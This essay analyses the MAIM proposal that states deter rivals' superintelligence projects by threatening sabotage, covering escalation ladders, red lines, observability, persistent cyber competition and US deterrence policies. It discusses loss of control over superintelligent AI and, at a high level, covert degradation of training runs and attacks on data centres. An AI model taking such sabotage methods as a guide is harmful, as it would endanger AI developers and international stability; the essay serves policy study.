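The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and his co-authors think that a state with sole control of such a system could develop weapons its rivals couldn't counter, such as a reliable missile shield or a way to locate every nuclear submarine. This might give it what they call a "strategic monopoly" on power. If the state lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have reason to stop the project whether or not they expected its owner to keep control.

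Six months later, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that the most dangerous step would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then become overwhelming. They also think rivals could disrupt such a project, because its data centres would be too large and hot to move underground easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

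Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang arrange the possible responses as a ladder. States begin by spying on a rival's project and may then secretly degrade its training runs. The next steps are open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development, points out that a ladder gives the target chances to back down and lets the attacker find out whether milder measures are enough.

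MAIM also requires states to stay vulnerable, because a state that made its own laboratories invulnerable would remove the threat that is supposed to hold it back. Its proponents want governments to explain their escalation ladders to each other, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see some of what happens inside them. Hendrycks adds in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), his post announcing the paper, that protecting AI projects against terrorists is arguably much more important than making them secure against superpowers.

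It is hard to tell how much of this the three think has already happened. They write in their abstract that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, in their summary that states are "approaching" it, and in their introduction that it "could emerge". Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, complain that they can't tell whether MAIM is a forecast or a recommendation. The weaker claims are easier to believe, because AI projects are vulnerable and rivals presumably spy on them. But deterrence also needs a threat that the target has heard, and MIRI asked in April 2025 why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage, apart from export controls.

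### From preventive sabotage to threatened sabotage

When Hendrycks announced the paper in March 2025, the summary predicted that states trying to survive "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the 14 April version, the same sentence predicts that they "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence".

Replacing "preventively" with "threaten" turns an attack into a warning. In the hypothetical case of states A and B, where A fears B's AI project, B can then decide whether to heed the warning. The change from "competing" to "destabilizing" projects matters at least as much. If A may sabotage any project that competes with its own, B can avoid sabotage only by giving up serious work on AI. But if A threatens only destabilizing projects, B can safely continue the others and so has something to lose by pursuing a destabilizing one, which deterrence requires.

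This was probably a change of emphasis rather than a change of mind. The three had already written of rivals "threatening sabotage" in TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published the week of the first release, and they kept "preventive sabotage" in the April abstract. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* included both threats and attacks, stating that rivals would "threaten or employ preventive sabotage to deter or disrupt" a project. A threat and an attack can belong to one policy if the target hears the threat and goes ahead with its project anyway, but they are separate policies if the attacker never made a threat that the target understood.

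In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja described MAIM as "AI preemption" and compared it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The usual term for this is prevention. They would answer that a bid for total dominance can count as an act of war, and that rivals would see it as an imminent threat to their survival. That might be true of a system about to disable a rival's nuclear forces, but it is much less convincing for a training run that might lead to such a system after another year of research.

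They also give what is probably the clearest account of how the ideas fit together. They say states will drift into "unstructured preemption" by default, and MAIM's proposals are meant to convert this into deterrence. On that account, states will be tempted by prevention and would have to build deterrence.

### Five tests and three ways to sabotage

Whatever A's officials call a campaign, five questions help to classify it:

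1. Does A demand anything of B?
2. Does A hold force in reserve?
3. Does the sabotage stop if B complies?
4. Does B know who did it and why?
5. Does A want to stay ahead of B, or to keep B from ever having the system?

Suppose that A could act against B in one of three ways. It could run a campaign of secret degradation, in which its operators spoil some of B's data or a training run every few weeks. It could announce a red line, telling B that it will wreck B's cluster if B lets AI systems do AI research without people, and only watch until then. Or it could launch a single disabling attack, destroying the power and cooling equipment of B's main data centre without warning.

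| Test | Secret degradation | Announced red line | Single disabling attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demand | None | Do not start autonomous AI research | None |
| Force in reserve | Unnecessary | Essential | Unnecessary |
| Stops if B complies | B has nothing to comply with | Yes, and it need never start | B has nothing to comply with |
| B knows who and why | Probably not at first | Yes | B may guess |
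| Aim | Could be either | To bar one activity | To bar the system |
| Best description | Persistent competition or prevention | Deterrence | Preventive attack |

The questions about demands, reserves, compliance and knowledge separate deterrence from everything else, but they can't separate persistent competition from prevention. Those two differ only in what A is trying to achieve, which is the hardest thing for an outsider to observe.

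Real cases could move from one column to another. The announced red line becomes compellence if B has already started the forbidden research, and the disabling attack becomes a campaign if B rebuilds and A strikes again.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody can identify the saboteur. This is true of deterrence by denial, because B only has to expect its project to fail. But B still has to realise that someone sabotaged the project and know which activity provoked the sabotage. Otherwise it may blame the failure on its chips and buy better ones.

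Secret degradation deters poorly, judged by the inequality G < (p − q) × C. While B blames faulty hardware, it believes the chance of an attack is zero whether it goes ahead (p) or holds back (q). The right-hand side is then zero, so any gain G is enough for B to go ahead. Suppose B later finds the intruders and learns that they have been damaging everything it trains, including harmless commercial models. B may then put both p and q at 0.5. It is more afraid of an attack than before, but it still has no reason to hold back, because the right-hand side is still zero.

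### Whether the threat of sabotage would deter

An announced red line passes the tests for deterrence, but it might not work. MIRI lists seven conditions for success. B must be unable to do the dangerous thing without crossing the line, A must be able to monitor the line, and B must understand it. A needs both the means and the will to carry out the threat. The threatened harm has to exceed B's gain, and B has to respond to incentives. MIRI thinks red lines are MAIM's biggest weakness.

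AI systems already help with AI research, and each new model can do a little more of it. A rival could therefore approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections, but A can't credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs those inspections to detect. A might instead have to threaten targets it can already see, such as B's ordinary data centres, which would be much more provocative.

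Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need precise lines. Nobody knows exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". Hendrycks and Khoja offer one fairly definite line, a huge fleet of AI systems developing the next generation of AI without people, and expect rivals to clarify the rest through talks.

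An ambiguous threshold probably works better for the power grid than it would for AI. Everyone would recognise a national blackout, even if the exact threshold is unclear, whereas two governments could look at the same half-automated laboratory and disagree about whether anything had happened. Drawing the line at full automation would be clearer but may be too late. MIRI worries that recursive self-improvement could move too fast for a rival to respond, while Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections allow months or years. MIRI would prefer to draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. This is easier to monitor but would also delay many of AI's benefits.

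Even a clear line is of little use if A can't see what B is doing. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies will count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Progress may also come in bursts, or in many laboratories at once. The spying that lets A monitor B's progress would also let A steal B's methods, so B can't safely tolerate it.

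Arnold worries about both missed breakthroughs and false alarms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that China was racing for superintelligence. Some invented figures show how common such mistakes could be. Suppose B has 200 large AI projects, of which 10 are dangerous. A's analysts correctly flag 90 percent of the dangerous projects but also flag 10 percent of the harmless ones, which gives 9 dangerous projects and 19 harmless ones. If A sabotages all 28, about two-thirds of its attacks will hit harmless projects.

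These errors wouldn't necessarily stop the threat from deterring. A dangerous project would face a 90 percent chance of attack and a harmless one only 10 percent, so B's developers would still have a good reason to avoid dangerous projects. But if they all did, A's analysts would still flag about 20 harmless projects, and every attack would be a mistake. Poor observation may therefore threaten peace more than it weakens deterrence.

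There is also a problem with what the threat takes away. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary published by the research organisation RAND, object that a state which halts its programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged. It may as well try. To put this in symbols, let V be the value of the finished system, K the cost of the project and s the chance that sabotage ruins it. If holding back is worth nothing, B will hold back only when (1 − s) × V is less than K, which rearranges to:

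s > 1 − K / V

If the system is worth ten times its cost, sabotage has to succeed more than 90 percent of the time to deter a rival from building it. If it is worth a hundred times its cost, the threshold is 99 percent. MAIM's proponents think superintelligence could bring lasting dominance, which would make the system enormously valuable and denial harder. MIRI concludes that the state threatening sabotage would probably also have to threaten wider punishment, with a much greater risk of war.

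Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a rival that races regardless. The rival would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, leaving less for research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid the worst attacks. This fallback is reasonable, but it no longer depends on B deciding to hold back. It resembles the friction argument for persistent engagement, though they don't make the comparison.

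The RAND authors also doubt that the arrangement would be stable. They foresee each side watching the other with near paranoia and a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a passage Mazarr later repeated in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. He argues that the Cold War stayed cold because neither side could destroy the other's weapons in a first strike, whereas MAIM uses the first strike as its enforcement mechanism. Wildeford and Delaney compare MAIM against seven features that made nuclear deterrence work. They find four missing, including clear red lines and visible attacks, and the other three doubtful.

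Hendrycks and Khoja consider mutual assured destruction (MAD) the wrong standard for judging mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), since MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation, and they argue that the dangers come from the race to superintelligence itself. They are partly right, because governments would misread each other's AI projects even without MAIM. But a threat of sabotage gives a state another reason to hide its work and finish before a rival can act. Whether MAIM makes the race safer depends on whether its inspections and talks begin before states feel that pressure.

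### The case for persistent competition

Sabotage might become routine without deterring anyone. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 percent chance that, if so, Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down if they do. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 25 percent that MAIM works roughly as Hendrycks and his co-authors predict. The same estimates imply a chance of about 17 percent (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that sabotage causes such a delay but the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would involve open war, but in others sabotage might continue for years without either side treating it as decisive.

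MIRI's essay describes something like this in two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*. Players representing the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret, and both sides kept developing AI, but more slowly. The author had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development. The sample is small and the players know that nothing is at stake, so the games show what players find plausible rather than what governments would do. But the pattern of play looks much more like persistent competition than mutual deterrence.

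Treating sabotage as persistent competition also avoids many of MAIM's difficulties. A makes no demand, so it needn't convince B that a threat is credible or that complying would spare it. The two governments needn't agree on a red line. A also needn't know how close B is to superintelligence, because a month's delay helps A whether B is two years from a breakthrough or ten. A mistake also does much less harm if A spoils a harmless training run than if it bombs a harmless data centre.

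Small operations could add up to a lead of several months for A. Secrecy helps both governments avoid a crisis, since B can quietly repair the damage instead of having to answer a public attack. Delaney notes that cyberattacks are already normal between rivals, while missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. States may therefore find it easy to start on the lower steps of MAIM's escalation ladder but very hard to go further.

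Mazarr's view of AI progress also fits this reading, although he rejects sabotage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with no single moment at which one side could seize absolute power. Without such a moment, A has little use for a decisive attack but many opportunities for small ones. In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a reader defending MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's model counts as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two states. Persistence theorists likewise treat theft and sabotage as ways to gain a relative advantage.

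This case is an inference from two separate bodies of work. Fischerkeller, Goldman and Harknett developed their theory for cyber operations in general, and MAIM's main critics judge it as deterrence or preventive war without discussing persistent engagement. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to connecting the two when they say that Cyber Command's mandate includes preparing to disrupt rivals' technology "even in low-stakes situations", but they say this to show that states will have the means to carry out MAIM's threats.

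Lori Reynolds, a retired general who led the Marine Corps' cyber forces, said in April 2026 that AI would probably strain persistent engagement, which the military built around a few sophisticated adversaries. According to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026), she called the model "insufficient by itself", though she still wanted American forces to engage adversaries constantly, as far from home as they could. She apparently worried that AI will produce more capable attackers, a concern that has no direct bearing on whether the United States should attack AI laboratories.

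### Survival, purpose and the risk of a misleading label

Persistence theorists describe rivals who can lose a round and keep competing, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a contest that a state might lose forever, and compare the winner to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. If A believed it might lose forever, it wouldn't settle for spoiling an occasional training run, and B would not calmly accept the damage if it feared losing forever to A. This would be what Healey and Snyder call a competition for dominance, in which unspoken limits are least likely to hold.

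If Mazarr is right that AI progress will be gradual, the stakes may never arrive all at once, and each round of competition will look like ordinary technological rivalry. He reports that Chinese experts mostly see it that way so far. But he also accepts that perceptions matter at least as much as reality, and that crossing a single obvious threshold could change them. Persistent competition therefore describes the long early part of an AI race better than the moment when one side thinks it is about to lose.

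American doctrine also fits AI sabotage awkwardly, because Congress and the Pentagon designed it to counter hostile cyber activity, and a Chinese laboratory training a general-purpose model may not be attacking anyone. US cyber leaders were still discussing how to counter China's digital tactics when they addressed a Senate subcommittee in January 2026, according to The Watch's *U.S. launches counter cyber defense initiative to deter CCP infiltration* (2026).

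Supporters of the persistent-competition reading could answer that practice already goes beyond this purpose. Cyber Command has supported strikes on Iran's nuclear sites, and the persistence theorists count Stuxnet among their examples. Some AI developers might also fall within the narrower purpose, if their models helped to break into American networks. These are good reasons to think that the theory can accommodate sabotage of research, but they don't show that existing policy authorises it. The mandate that Hendrycks and Khoja mention covers spying and preparing attacks. Using those attacks on a laboratory that had done nothing hostile would be a new mission that needed its own justification.

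A more worrying possibility is that officials would call a preventive campaign "competition" because it sounds milder. A commander can approve routine competition, but a president would have to decide on a preventive attack on another great power, and most lawyers would question it. A's behaviour when B is about to succeed anyway would help to show whether the campaign is competition or prevention. If A only wants an advantage, it can accept B finishing a few months late and will turn to its own next system, but if it wants to keep B from ever having the system, it will use stronger methods as B gets closer. MAIM's ladder from hidden sabotage to physical attack makes sense for coercion or prevention but has no obvious place in a contest meant to continue indefinitely.

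A's own leaders may find the boundary less clear than this suggests. They may want a lead at first and become frightened later, or one ministry may want a lead while another wants to block the rival permanently. In Iran's case, the attackers eventually moved from malware to bombing. Mixed motives are a reason to review a campaign regularly and ask what would end it. The label can still do harm, because a government that thinks of its sabotage as routine may not notice when its purpose has changed.

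### Routine sabotage and the deterrent threat

Routine sabotage raises q, which is a problem for A if it hopes to run a campaign of light sabotage while keeping a heavier attack in reserve.

This can still work if the two levels of harm are far enough apart. Suppose B faces a 50 percent chance of attack whatever it does, but expects an attack to cause 10 units of harm if it holds back and 100 if it crosses the line. Crossing the line then adds 50 − 5 = 45 to B's expected losses, which exceeds a gain of 20. But B has to know that attacks will remain light if it holds back. If it finds unfamiliar software throughout its cluster and comes to expect 70 units of harm even when it holds back, crossing the line adds only 50 − 35 = 15, which is less than the gain, so B goes ahead.

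Hendrycks and Khoja are more optimistic about small attacks. If talks fail, they say, early sabotage can show a rival that it has crossed a line, and Delaney agrees that gradual escalation can show where the lines are. A small attack might also prove that A could do worse. But B gets the message only if it recognises the sabotage, knows roughly who was responsible and connects it with a particular activity. A would therefore have to give up the deniability that makes persistent competition attractive.

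Sabotage also uses up methods that could be needed later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher, who work at MIRI, ask whether workable methods might run out as each side uses them and strengthens its defences. If so, a long campaign would leave A with less to threaten with when the danger was greatest. A could hold its best access in reserve, but would then give up some of the advantage that persistent competition is supposed to bring.

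Persistence theorists would tell B to fix its weaknesses before A exploits them, but Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals might see as a drastic escalation, because they think mutual vulnerability keeps everyone cautious. If both sides follow the persistence theorists, the vulnerability that MAIM depends on will shrink, and the remaining threats will be more escalatory. This conflict is again an inference, but it suggests that governments can't treat persistent engagement as a gentler way of carrying out MAIM.

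### Deterring attacks on American AI developers

Some American proposals aim to deter the sabotage that MAIM depends on. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society what would do most for AI security. A national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI assets ranked first for importance but outside the top ten for cost-effectiveness.

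The strategy would include a detailed and largely secret policy to guide the government's response to different acts, such as stealing a model or attacking a data centre. A shorter public statement would warn rivals of consequences, which could include economic sanctions and diplomatic measures, without specifying each one. Gekker and colleagues think the strategy is urgently needed because private companies own the leading AI systems and the government has never made clear what it would do to protect them. No government office is currently responsible for deciding this.

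They acknowledge several difficulties. The government can usually identify the source of a major cyber operation but may struggle to prove it in public. A commitment that is too rigid could force an escalation, while one that is too vague might not deter anyone. If Washington names certain companies as strategic assets, it may also draw attention to valuable, poorly defended targets. They therefore aim only to make attacks rarer and less severe.

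This would be ordinary deterrence by the five tests, because it has a demand, a threat in reserve and a way for the rival to avoid punishment. Wildeford and Delaney discuss a harsher version, in which the United States would commit itself to massive retaliation, protect its projects and make it hard for China to judge their progress. China might then decide that sabotage was more dangerous than falling behind. They note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review already allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines and escalation ladders.

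The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* also urges a quick and decisive response. It accuses Chinese developers, often with support from the Communist Party, of stealing, subverting and sabotaging American AI. The best-documented state operations so far involve theft, which calls for a different penalty from the destruction of a data centre. If Washington punished every theft as sabotage, it would have little room to increase the penalty if real sabotage followed.

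Any such policy would be harder to combine with continuous American sabotage of Chinese laboratories. China would gain less from leaving American developers alone if its own laboratories were attacked anyway. The United States could argue that its operations were lighter or had a better purpose, but it would have to persuade the Chinese engineers who were repairing the damage.

Other proposals rely less on threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand it. OODA Loop's *Competing with China in Cyberspace* recommends that the United States "out-build" China instead of trying to out-hack it, which would be persistent competition without the sabotage. Mazarr proposes resilience, continued investment, better intelligence, and formal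 commitments by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI progress. Only the commitments directly address B's fear of being sabotaged even if it holds back. But neither government could easily prove that it was keeping its promise while its spies were still inside the other's laboratories.
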